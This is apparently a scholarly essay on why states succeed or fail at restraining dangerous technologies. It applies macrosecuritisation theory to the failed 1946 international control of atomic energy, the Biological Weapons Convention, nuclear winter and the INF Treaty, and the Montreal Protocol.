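Synthetic biology, the design and re-engineering of living things, shows how hard it can be to agree on limits while a technology is new. Governments could still shape the field because no powerful, established industry protects it. Yet they have agreed on little beyond non-binding guidance, such as the World Health Organization's guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes. Most of the research takes place in a few industrialised countries and China. Poorer countries have asked for a share of the technology or for protection from its risks, while the United States has resisted rules that might weaken its companies' patents or burden them with risk assessments.

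Nuclear power shows how restraint can be harder once a technology is established. By 2024, 32 countries had reactors, and governments understood the risks of accidents and waste far better than in the 1950s. Within a year of the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, they adopted two agreements, on early notification of accidents and on assistance, and in 1994 they added a Convention on Nuclear Safety. By then, nuclear power had strong links to armed forces, funding agencies and universities, and to international bodies that promoted it. Rabitz argues that the treaties mostly turned existing non-binding rules into law, and that lock-in prevented anything more ambitious.

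Rabitz thinks that stronger rules would have brought larger gains for the states involved, which is plausible but hard to establish because no treaties with such rules were written. The history of arms control also includes clear exceptions to the argument. In 1967, only ten years after the first satellite, states banned nuclear weapons from orbit in a binding treaty that has lasted, so early agreements can be firm when the military value still looks small. Leaders can also overcome lock-in when they want change badly enough, as with the INF Treaty, which eliminated missiles that both sides had already deployed, along with the military plans that relied on them.

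Rabitz points out that the perceived danger and the perceived advantage may both grow with time, a difficulty that Sears's theory needs to include. Suppose that when a weapon is new, leaders put the harm from a catastrophe at 15 and the advantage at 1. The ratio of harm to advantage is below 20, so they will not agree to hold back. Ten years later, better evidence has raised their estimate of the harm to 80, while the advantage has grown to 2. The ratio is now 40, and conditional restraint is possible. After another ten years the harm has reached 110, but armies now depend on the weapon and the advantage is 6. The ratio has fallen to about 18, so leaders will no longer agree to restraint, even though they fear the weapon more than ever.

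*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* applies Collingridge's dilemma to the atomic bomb. When the bomb was new, political leaders disagreed about whether it endangered all of humanity, and by the time most people recognised the danger, states had built their defences around it. The article expects the same problem with climate engineering. Governments might spray sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth while continuing to burn fossil fuels. If a war or a pandemic then stopped the spraying, temperatures could soar. Because an interruption might be unlikely in any one year, each government would be tempted to continue. The lock-in would go beyond habit and vested interests, since a sudden stop would itself cause the catastrophe. Governments that chose restraint late would therefore have to phase out the spraying over decades.

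### Treating a threat as permanent

Better timing may not be enough if policymakers cannot take in the idea that humanity might end. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, argue that modern politics rests on the assumption that time will continue indefinitely. Sovereign states make laws, borrow money and sign treaties as though there will always be a future in which these apply. Someone who warns that humanity might end challenges that assumption and the system of states that depends on it.

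Uchaev and Kvartalnov say that policymakers respond by "eternalising" the danger, which means interpreting it as something humanity can live with for ever. A minister can accept that nuclear weapons are terrible and still treat them as a lasting feature of the world that each government in turn will manage, as governments manage crime. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find this tendency in the discussions on the international control of atomic energy in the 1940s and in the debates on climate cooperation between 1987 and 1992.

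The idea of eternalising a threat fills a gap in the game, which assumes that leaders can put a number on how bad the end of civilisation would be. Officials who eternalise a threat may accept every scientific finding about it but assume that somebody will always cope. They therefore leave the end of civilisation out of their calculations and act on a low estimate of the harm. NATO's promise to remain a nuclear alliance for as long as nuclear weapons exist seems to be an example, since it sets no date for ending either the weapons or the alliance's nuclear role.

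But the system of sovereign states was present in every case, so it cannot by itself explain why some warnings succeeded. Uchaev and Kvartalnov avoid this difficulty by judging that no attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far, whereas Sears counted the warnings about nuclear winter and the spread of nuclear weapons as successes. They disagree partly because success depends on how the threat is defined. A treaty that stops more countries from getting nuclear weapons succeeds against proliferation but fails to remove the threat from weapons that already exist.

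Their argument may work better as an explanation of which demands governments reject. States seem to accept warnings more readily when the remedy, such as a ban on one group of chemicals, leaves their sovereignty intact than when it requires them to hand their most powerful weapons to an international authority. If so, campaigners who want restraint should ask for limits that states can adopt without giving up sovereignty, and should be wary of presenting humanity's survival as an argument against the state itself.

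### Restraint as a national interest

Lewis-Jones similarly concludes that states will adopt existential security only if they can present it as being in their own national security interest. This appears to contradict Sears, who argues that macrosecuritisation fails because national securitisation prevails. It is also in tension with Lewis-Jones's argument in *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival* that the securitisation of humanity has to "overwhelm" that of deterrence and replace the whole nuclear order.

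The contradiction mostly disappears if we separate what a government wants to protect from what it fears. National securitisation, as Sears used the term, combines concern for the nation with fear of a rival, but a government can keep the concern for the nation and fear the weapon instead. "This pathogen could kill all our citizens, wherever it escapes" and "Our enemy may get this pathogen first" both appeal to the national interest, but the first supports a treaty with the rival and the second supports a race.

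In the game, each state counts only its own losses, and at *C* = 100 each will still refrain if it trusts the other to do so. Restraint requires leaders to see that the weapon threatens their own country more than the rival's lead does. Lewis-Jones is right that most governments will find this easier to accept than an appeal to love of humanity.

A modest concern for people in other countries, added to ordinary self-interest, can be enough to make mutual restraint possible. A country with a twentieth of the world's people might value its own losses in a catastrophe at 40, which by itself is too low for any agreement to hold in a single round. If its leaders gave foreigners' losses even a tenth of the weight they gave their own citizens', the total would rise to 116, and they would be willing to refrain as long as the other side did. If they weighed everyone equally, the total would rise to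 800, and they would refrain even if the other side did not.

Lewis-Jones asks why states that recognise the nuclear danger have not acted on it in this way. The United States acknowledged in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that deterrence alone will not reduce nuclear dangers, and recommended more arms control, yet it kept its arsenal. Lewis-Jones attributes this to states' attachment to their identity as nuclear powers. A simpler explanation, based on the game, is that leaders may see the danger clearly and still doubt that their rivals will hold back. Both explanations may be right, but they call for different remedies, because better verification would ease mistrust but do little to change how attached states are to being nuclear powers.

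A purely national case for restraint also holds only while restraint serves the national interest, a weakness that Lewis-Jones does not address. If the rival grows stronger, or a new technology could give the state an advantage, leaving the treaty may then serve its interests better. President George W. Bush justified abandoning the ABM Treaty in this way, saying that it hindered the government's ability to protect Americans from attacks by terrorists and hostile states.

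## The failure to control atomic energy, 1942–1946

Sears's earliest case is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control, which had failed by the end of 1946. The United States then had about seven atomic bombs, enough to kill hundreds of thousands of people but not to wipe out humanity. The scientists who warned of catastrophe were therefore asking governments to fear an arms race that had barely begun.

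### The scientists' campaign

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took the warning to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Franklin Roosevelt that August, while the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, was still secret. Bohr wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks on control. He asked for a full exchange of information and some "guarantee of common security", but did not explain how control would work. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that the August meeting mainly left Roosevelt wondering whether Bohr was a security risk. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

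Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had lobbied the US government in 1939 to start a bomb programme, was trying to limit its consequences by 1945. He helped write the Franck Report of June 1945, in which scientists at the programme's Chicago laboratory warned the War Department that secrecy would not preserve the American lead for long. They also argued against a surprise attack on Japan because it would make a later agreement on controlling atomic weapons harder to reach, but the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki two months later.

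The campaign had more success with officials who already knew about the bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who managed wartime research for the government, told the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Stimson at first hoped to trade atomic information for political liberalisation in the Soviet Union. A year later he had given up on that and proposed a covenant under which the Soviet Union would not develop the bomb, and the West would promise not to use it and would share the peaceful applications. Stimson was about to retire, so he risked little by proposing it. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, changed his mind in late 1945 after finding that the bomb did not help in negotiations with the Soviets. His support was useful, but it is little evidence that he thought humanity was in danger.

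Governments soon agreed publicly on the principle. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the Soviet Union joined them in December. As Wu (1972) recounts in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, the General Assembly created the commission in January 1946 without a dissenting vote and asked it to propose how to eliminate atomic weapons. American voters were less sure. In surveys from September 1945, about 70 per cent did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long.

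### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee led by his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study international control. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, taught the others the science and drafted most of the report, which came out in March.

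The consultants started from the fact that atomic power and atomic bombs need largely the same materials and plants. If governments could own these plants and only had to promise not to make bombs, inspectors would have to detect when a lawful plant was being used to make them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, estimates that a single diffusion plant, which separates out the kind of uranium used in bombs, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked, and they might still miss a new process they had never heard of. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a motive to cheat.

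The consultants therefore proposed to take the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, refine the ore and run the plants that made explosive material. It would also research weapons itself, so that it knew at least as much as anyone trying to evade it. Governments could still run power stations and research laboratories with fuel from the Authority.

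This would make inspection much simpler. A government that opened its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules whatever it meant to do with the ore, so inspectors would not have to work out its intentions. A government could still seize the Authority's plants on its territory, but its purpose would be obvious. The consultants wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that after a seizure the other countries would have facilities of their own and time to respond.

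The fuel for power stations was a weak point. Oppenheimer hoped to "denature" it by mixing in another isotope (a variant of the same element) that would make it useless in a bomb. The consultants admitted in their report that a country with enough skill and equipment could reverse this, and other scientists soon criticised the plan for relying on it. Denaturing never became the safeguard the consultants had hoped for. Without it, an ordinary power station could supply bomb material, and inspectors would again have to watch what its owners did with the fuel.

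The report also left most of the timetable to later negotiation. According to the text at Atomic Archive, the order of the steps would affect whether nations accepted the plan but not whether it could operate. The United States would keep its bombs and plants during the transition. In a passage that Soviet officials could also read, the consultants assured American readers that their country would be in a "favorable position" if the plan broke down in that period.

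### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote their plan. He presented his version to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered with a very different proposal five days later.

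| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines and refineries | International ownership | Private industry, under licence or inspection | No international ownership |
| Penalties for violations | None stated | Swift and certain punishment, possibly by atomic attack | Whatever each country's own laws provide |
| Veto in the UN Security Council | Not discussed | No veto on atomic matters | Veto stays |
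| First step | Control of raw materials | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| End of the American arsenal | Last stage | Once no other state can build a bomb | Within three months of the treaty's entry into force |

According to OSTI's *International control*, a US Energy Department history, the consultants had said nothing about enforcement because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch thought that a treaty without penalties was worthless, and that a great power should not be able to veto its own punishment. The dispute over the veto took up much of the negotiations, although it mattered very little. As Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out, if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they liked, including by going to war. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was vital,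 which left him little room to compromise.

Two of Baruch's other changes did more damage. He returned mines and refineries to private companies, which weakened the clearest warning signal in the original plan because inspectors would again have to watch lawful mines for signs of diversion. He also made the sequence of steps more one-sided. The consultants had put raw materials first too, but Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet resources before the United States disclosed anything comparable. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that the United States would give up its stockpile only after the authority could ensure that nobody else was able to build a bomb. Until then, the United States could take the Soviet information and withdraw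 from the plan.

Gromyko's proposal was just as one-sided, but in the Soviet Union's favour. It required the Americans to destroy their bombs almost at once and then trust Soviet courts to punish any Soviet violation.

In the autumn the Soviet position appeared to soften. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin to approve a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. Cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Molotov was responding to American criticism that the Soviet proposals left out international control. The new bodies would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

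At the end of December the UN commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, which could not adopt the plan over a Soviet veto. Talks continued until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

### Rivalry in Washington

Sears's three conditions (a stable distribution of power, the influence of domestic groups, and leaders' beliefs) fit the American side well. The war had ended with two great powers and no settled relationship between them. The United States was also demobilising very fast, with nearly seven million soldiers gone from its army by April 1946, and Wu describes how the government tried to use the bomb as a substitute for troops. The United States therefore seemed to have more to lose by giving up the bomb in 1946 than it might have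 had a year earlier.

The expected length of the American monopoly mattered just as much. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. He based this partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's best uranium, so few people could challenge the estimate. Bush, Conant and Szilard thought the Soviet Union could move much faster, but secrecy rules kept them from making their case. The Soviet Union took four years. Expecting to lose the monopoly that soon would have given the American government good reason to bargain it away while it still had value, but under Groves's estimate the government could wait.

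Groves was also the most powerful domestic opponent of international control. When news of Soviet atomic spies broke in February 1946, possibly through a leak from Groves, public support for cooperation fell. Byrnes had already offended leading senators by excluding them from atomic diplomacy. The scientists spent much of 1946 campaigning for civilian control of America's own atomic programme. That July, Congress passed a law that created a civilian commission but banned the exchange of industrial information with other countries until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards. Wu suggests that this may have made foreign governments doubt American promises.

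Truman was attracted to international control but never firmly committed to it. By mid-1946, he had decided that concessions would not work against what he saw as an aggressive Soviet foreign policy. His belief in a long monopoly came directly from Groves, and he did not know how few bombs the United States had until Lilienthal took stock in 1947. Domestic influence largely produced Truman's beliefs, so it is hard to say how much each contributed, although Sears treats domestic influence and leaders' beliefs as separate variables.

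### Rivalry in Moscow

The distribution of power gave Stalin a reason to build the bomb. The Soviet Union had a huge army but a ruined economy and no atomic weapons. Even if both sides had carried out the Baruch Plan honestly, American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb and Soviet scientists would not. The United States and its friends also dominated the United Nations. The Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who advised the delegation, expected any international authority to be American in practice.

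Domestic politics explains much less about Soviet atomic policy, because Stalin decided it personally. In October 1946 Skobel'tsyn urged Molotov to be more active in the negotiations, and later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. But Skobel'tsyn's concern was tactical, since he worried that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification. Sears's second variable is more useful for explaining governments in which officials compete to persuade decision-makers.

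Stalin's beliefs mattered most. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he seemed to fear neither the bomb's destructive power nor an arms race, and thought he could catch up or compensate with larger conventional forces. He had launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the American plan. His lack of alarm was not absurd when the world had only a few bombs, but it meant that even a thoroughly frightened American president would have had no partner in restraint.

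### Could anyone have made control safe?

A sceptic might say that beliefs hardly mattered, because no agreement could have been safe even for governments that feared the bomb. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed where the Soviet plants were. Stalin had good reason to worry about this, because American military planners were then struggling to choose targets in the Soviet Union for lack of intelligence, and several generals favoured a preventive war. Openness was risky for the Americans too, since it would have revealed how small their arsenal was. And any order of steps favoured one side, as the Baruch and Gromyko proposals had shown.

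These were serious problems, but the two governments made little effort to solve them. They could have tried smaller steps in parallel, such as pausing American bomb production while surveyors worked in both countries. In December 1945 the State Department had drawn up a plan that allowed a new stage of control to begin before the previous one was complete, but Truman objected and Byrnes had to restore the stricter stages. In July 1946, while Baruch's plan was under discussion, the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific.

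Inspectors would also have had less to verify in 1946 than in later years. One country owned all the bombs and all the plants that had made material for them. Inspectors would have had to search for hidden mines and new plants, but not for warheads that several countries might have hidden from earlier arsenals.

### Did either government mean it?

Another explanation is that both governments negotiated in bad faith. This fits the Soviet record closely. Historians believe that Gromyko's proposal was propaganda and that Stalin did not expect the Americans to accept it. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up building the bomb. Molotov's cables show how carefully the Soviet leaders followed the talks, but the Wilson Center warns that their interest does not mean they wanted an agreement, or even thought one possible.

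Bad faith explains only part of the American record. Baruch and his team preferred no deal to one that required real concessions, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. But Lilienthal's consultants seem to have believed that their plan could work. Bad faith also does not explain why a government did not want an agreement. If the reason was that leaders feared their rival more than the bomb, the underlying explanation is still Sears's.

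Timing is the best evidence of why Washington's support for international control of atomic energy collapsed. Support fell in the first half of 1946, after the spy revelations, disputes over Iran and Turkey, and a long telegram in which the diplomat George Kennan argued that Soviet policy was inherently expansionist. This roughly matches Sears's theory, which predicts that support would fall as fear of the rival grew. If verification had been the main obstacle, support should have fallen as experts discovered technical problems, and if nobody had ever meant to agree, there would have been no real support to lose. The timing is not perfect evidence, since doubts about denaturing also became public that April. Still, Zaidi and Dafoe trace Truman's loss of interest to Soviet foreign policy.

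Moscow had no comparable change of mind, so the explanation for why Stalin did not accept international control has to come from documents. Soviet papers from before June 1946 that set out terms on which he would have stopped his programme would suggest that verification and sequencing were the real obstacles. Orders to prolong the talks until the bomb was ready would suggest bad faith. The strongest support for Sears's theory would be a record of Stalin taking the danger to humanity seriously but deciding that the United States was the greater threat. What historians have found so far suggests that he never gave the danger that much thought. If so, humanity securitisation never really competed in Moscow with the view that the United States was the main threat.

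The step that failed was therefore acceptance of the threat. The American government said publicly that there was no defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly of them, and for some months some of its officials were willing to put the danger ahead of the rivalry. Truman was never firmly willing to do so, and Stalin did not do so at all. The case supports the idea that restraint is unlikely without acceptance, but it cannot show whether acceptance would have been enough.

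Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more causes than it needed. They doubt that better policymaking would have saved the negotiations. They think only very different circumstances might have, such as military parity or leaders far more worried about an arms race. Both are close to Sears's conditions. But even two leaders convinced of the danger would have had to agree on who disclosed or disarmed first, and Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

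## Biological weapons, nuclear winter and the ozone layer

Stalin never accepted that the bomb endangered humanity and Truman never firmly did, so the atomic energy talks cannot show what the great powers do once they accept a threat. Gideon Futerman, summarising Sears, lists several later dangers for which macrosecuritisation at least partly succeeded, including biological weapons, nuclear winter and ozone depletion. In each of these three cases, the great powers went on to sign a treaty. A treaty supports the theory only if somebody presented the danger as one to all of humanity, the great powers accepted that it was, and they held back for that reason.

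### Biological weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of biological weapons but allowed states to own them, and both superpowers had programmes in the 1960s. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up such weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He spoke partly on humanity's behalf, warning of global epidemics and adding that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction".

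A few months earlier, in July 1969, Britain had proposed a draft treaty on biological weapons alone, because negotiators in Geneva were making no progress on chemical and biological weapons together. The Soviet Union opposed separating the two until March 1971. The superpowers then agreed on a text, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975.

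The Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, which it defines by purpose. Article I, quoted in E-International Relations' *The Threat of Biological Weapons*, rules out any germ or toxin whose kind or amount a state cannot justify by peaceful work such as preventing disease. This wording covers germs discovered or engineered since 1972, so the treaty does not go out of date. But it also means that whether a laboratory can legally grow anthrax depends on what the anthrax is for.

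The Biological Weapons Convention gives nobody the job of checking whether states comply. Under the British draft, the UN Secretary-General would have investigated complaints that a state had used biological weapons, but the superpowers left this out. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the United States and Russia can each veto an investigation of themselves.

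#### Why Nixon gave them up

The government's internal review in 1969 dealt mostly with American interests. Biological weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own troops. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons are also cheap, so by developing them the United States was showing poorer countries how to threaten a superpower. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew the national security adviser Henry Kissinger, pressed this last argument on the administration. Nixon told the speechwriter William Safire that if anyone used germs against the United States, it would respond with nuclear weapons.

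There was also a political motive. Protesters were attacking the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army nerve gas test in Utah. Giving up biological weapons was a fairly easy way to answer the critics while keeping chemical weapons.

Biological weapons had some military use. Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could infect animals across very large areas, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive programme. But the weapons added little for a country that could already destroy its enemies by other means. Nixon therefore had almost nothing to gain by building them and needed no assurance about his rival to give them up. He did so alone, more than two years before the treaty. His fear of global epidemics may have been sincere, but the decision did not depend on it.

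#### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the Convention in 1972 and then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug company and employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Together with the military, it worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Smallpox spreads from person to person and vaccination was ending around the world, so the smallpox work was closer to a threat to humanity than most of what Nixon had abandoned.

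In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not send inspectors. They learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

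Soviet scientists later said that many of them had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If their leaders believed this, mutual inspections might have helped, because inspectors could have shown that the American programme had ended. Less charitably, the Soviet leadership may have seen a chance to gain a lead in a weapon its rival had given up. In either case, Moscow's signature is poor evidence that it accepted that biological weapons endangered humanity.

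It is unclear whether the Convention counts as a success or a failure of macrosecuritisation. Sears found that the great powers agreed on the threat, but the abstract of his dissertation lists the Convention as one of three studies of "macrosecuritization (failure)", alongside atomic energy and artificial intelligence. The brackets may mean that not all three are failures. It is reasonable to judge agreement and conduct separately. The great powers agreed in public that biological weapons were a common danger, and one of them acted accordingly, but the other secretly did the opposite for about twenty years.

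#### The argument over inspections up to 2026

In the 1990s the parties negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss a determined cheat and might expose the secrets of its drug companies and biodefence laboratories. The first objection had some merit, because a weapons laboratory is hard to tell from an ordinary one.

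The parties tried again in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the Convention, with verification as one of its seven topics. The group decides by consensus and must report to a conference in 2027. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, describes the group's progress as of August. The chair calculated that delegates had agreed on 90.6 per cent of the draft text. But delegations had begun to object in public to paragraphs they had accepted in private, and verification, which had ended the talks in 2001, was still one of the hardest subjects. The United States questioned the term "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, less than a year after President Trump had promised the UN General Assembly an AI system to verify the treaty. India wanted any arrangement to apply equally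 to everyone. Russia and Iran had raised broader objections to the draft in recent sessions.

The draft would create two new mechanisms, one to review scientific advances and one to help countries with peaceful uses of biology, but neither would carry out inspections. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the August session ended with only a brief procedural report, and one more session remained, on 7–11 December. The chair has warned that anything the 2027 conference cannot put into effect immediately may have to wait for the next one, in 2032.

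Despite all this, Guthrie credits the Convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming as widespread as many people had feared. That may be right, but the treaty's influence is hard to separate from the doubts about the weapons' usefulness that persuaded Nixon, since a government that sees no use for biological weapons will obey the ban anyway.

### Nuclear winter

In December 1983, *Science* published a study by Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three other scientists on how a nuclear war would affect the climate. Burning cities would send up huge amounts of soot. Much of it would rise above the rain clouds, where rain could not wash it out, and absorb sunlight, leaving the ground below cold and dark. In the main scenario, temperatures in continental interiors fell to between −15 and −25 °C. A companion paper by biologists concluded that human extinction was possible.

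Few warnings have come closer to pure humanity securitisation than the warning of nuclear winter. The weapons would cause the danger whoever fired them, and it would reach neutral countries as well as the two sides. Sagan, an astronomer and well-known television presenter, announced the findings in a mass-circulation magazine before the journal published them. He proposed cutting the superpowers' arsenals below the level that might trigger the effect, which he put very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads. Soviet scientists reached similar conclusions with their own climate model, so Moscow did not have to trust American calculations.

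By 1986, more detailed models of nuclear winter suggested a milder cooling, which some researchers called a nuclear autumn, although they still expected crops to fail. Studies since 2007 have supported the idea of a severe and lasting effect, but researchers still dispute how much would burn and how high the soot would rise.

#### What the two leaders accepted

The warning about nuclear winter reached both leaders. In a *New York Times* interview in February 1985, Ronald Reagan recalled a nineteenth-century volcanic eruption that brought snow in July, and asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do if one volcano could do that. Mikhail Gorbachev said in an interview in 2000 that American and Soviet models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act.

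In November 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. In December 1987 they signed the INF Treaty. This sequence seems to fit macrosecuritisation theory well, with a warning in 1983, acceptance by 1985 and restraint in 1987.

Reagan had offered in November 1981 to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, and had used almost the same sentence about nuclear war in a radio address in April 1982. Both came before the 1983 study, so its warning cannot have produced the slogan or the basic bargain, though it may have made Reagan more attached to them.

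Many other factors pushed the leaders in the same direction. In October 1983 Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. He later learned that a NATO exercise that November had seriously alarmed Soviet officials. Gorbachev had a failing economy to rescue, and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 gave him a small, real example of radioactive contamination. The treaty became possible in February 1987, when he stopped insisting that it be tied to limits on Reagan's missile defence project.

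The INF Treaty's terms also don't fit the warning well. A government worried about soot would want fewer warheads that could set fire to cities. The treaty removed one class of missile but let both sides keep the warheads, and it left arsenals of more than 60,000 weapons mostly intact, far above Sagan's threshold. Military and alliance politics explain its scope much better. Soviet SS-20 missiles threatened western Europe, and the American Pershing II could reach Soviet targets within minutes.

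Some in Reagan's government drew nearly the opposite conclusion from nuclear winter. In a March 1985 report to Congress, the Defense Department accepted that the effect was possible but argued that it strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence. Officials can evidently take a danger to humanity seriously and still fit it into existing national strategy.

Gorbachev's statement is the best evidence for a causal link, but he made it some fifteen years later, and it reflects well on him. Notes from the Politburo, the Soviet leadership committee, would be stronger evidence if they showed him using nuclear winter in 1986 or 1987 to justify giving up the SS-20s. On present evidence, the warning probably strengthened a wish for arms control that Reagan and Gorbachev already had. It may have mattered more at their Reykjavik summit in October 1986, where they discussed abolishing nuclear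 weapons, but that meeting ended without agreement.

The treaty ended in 2019, even though new climate studies had by then made the warning stronger than it was in 1987. If acceptance of the danger had sustained the treaty, one would also expect the treaty to have lasted as long as the danger. Relations between Washington and Moscow had become much worse by 2019, so this part of the history does fit Sears, who expected governments to neglect the shared danger when they feared each other more.

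### The ozone layer

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, would destroy this ozone. CFCs are stable enough to reach the upper atmosphere intact. There, strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, soon passes it on and can then react with another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of them.

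British scientists reported in May 1985 that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Researchers have since confirmed that man-made chemicals are the primary cause of this ozone hole (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025, *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*). Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It at first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 changed this to a complete phase-out by 1996, with more time for poorer countries.

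The ozone hole's role in the negotiations is less clear than the dates suggest. When delegates agreed on the Protocol, scientists had not settled what caused the hole, and the aircraft measurements that pointed firmly to chlorine came out two weeks later. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote that the delegates never discussed Antarctica and worked from global models instead. The hole surely alarmed the public, and after scientists had explained its cause, it helped governments tighten the rules.

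Whether anyone presented ozone loss as an existential threat is also debatable. Campaigners and officials spoke mainly of skin cancer, cataracts and damage to crops. These are dangers to people everywhere, with no enemy to blame, so the warnings had the form of humanity securitisation. But few leaders said that civilisation was at stake, and environment ministries handled most of the work through ordinary diplomacy. They may have underestimated the danger, since NASA scientists calculated in 2009 that without controls, the world would have lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065.

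#### Why restraint was cheap

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that carrying out the original Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion. It put the benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths far into the future, at about $3.6 trillion, or about $1.4 trillion if no other country took part. The value the agency placed on deaths in the next century is open to dispute, but it would have to be more than 60 times too high to change the result. The United States had reason to act alone, and had already begun to do so by banning CFCs in most spray cans in 1978.

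Industry had less to fear from limits on CFCs than it first claimed. Fairly few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986. It was well placed to sell substitutes and preferred rules that also bound its European competitors. Substitutes did not exist for every use in 1987, but chemists found them faster than most people had expected.

Other governments needed more persuasion. The Soviet Union got permission to finish factories it was already building. China and India, whose people were just starting to buy refrigerators, stayed out at first. If they had built a large CFC industry, they could have offset much of the other countries' cuts.

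Trade measures discouraged countries from staying outside the Protocol. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members and, in time, to stop selling CFCs to them and to refuse their products that contained the gases, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, the market open to non-members shrank. A country that might have benefited from others' cuts without making its own now stood to lose customers and supplies.

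In 1990 governments met the objection that poor countries should not have to pay for a problem the rich had caused by creating the Multilateral Fund. Industrial countries contribute to the fund, which pays for work such as converting factories. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. UN agencies and the World Bank carry out the projects, according to *Expanding the Watch*, an article by the WMO, the UN's weather agency. This use of side payments to secure restraint suggests that Beijing and Delhi were responding to the terms at least as much as to the science.

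Instruments can detect banned gases in the air, which helps with verification, but no similar method would have found Biopreparat's smallpox. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

#### The position in 2026

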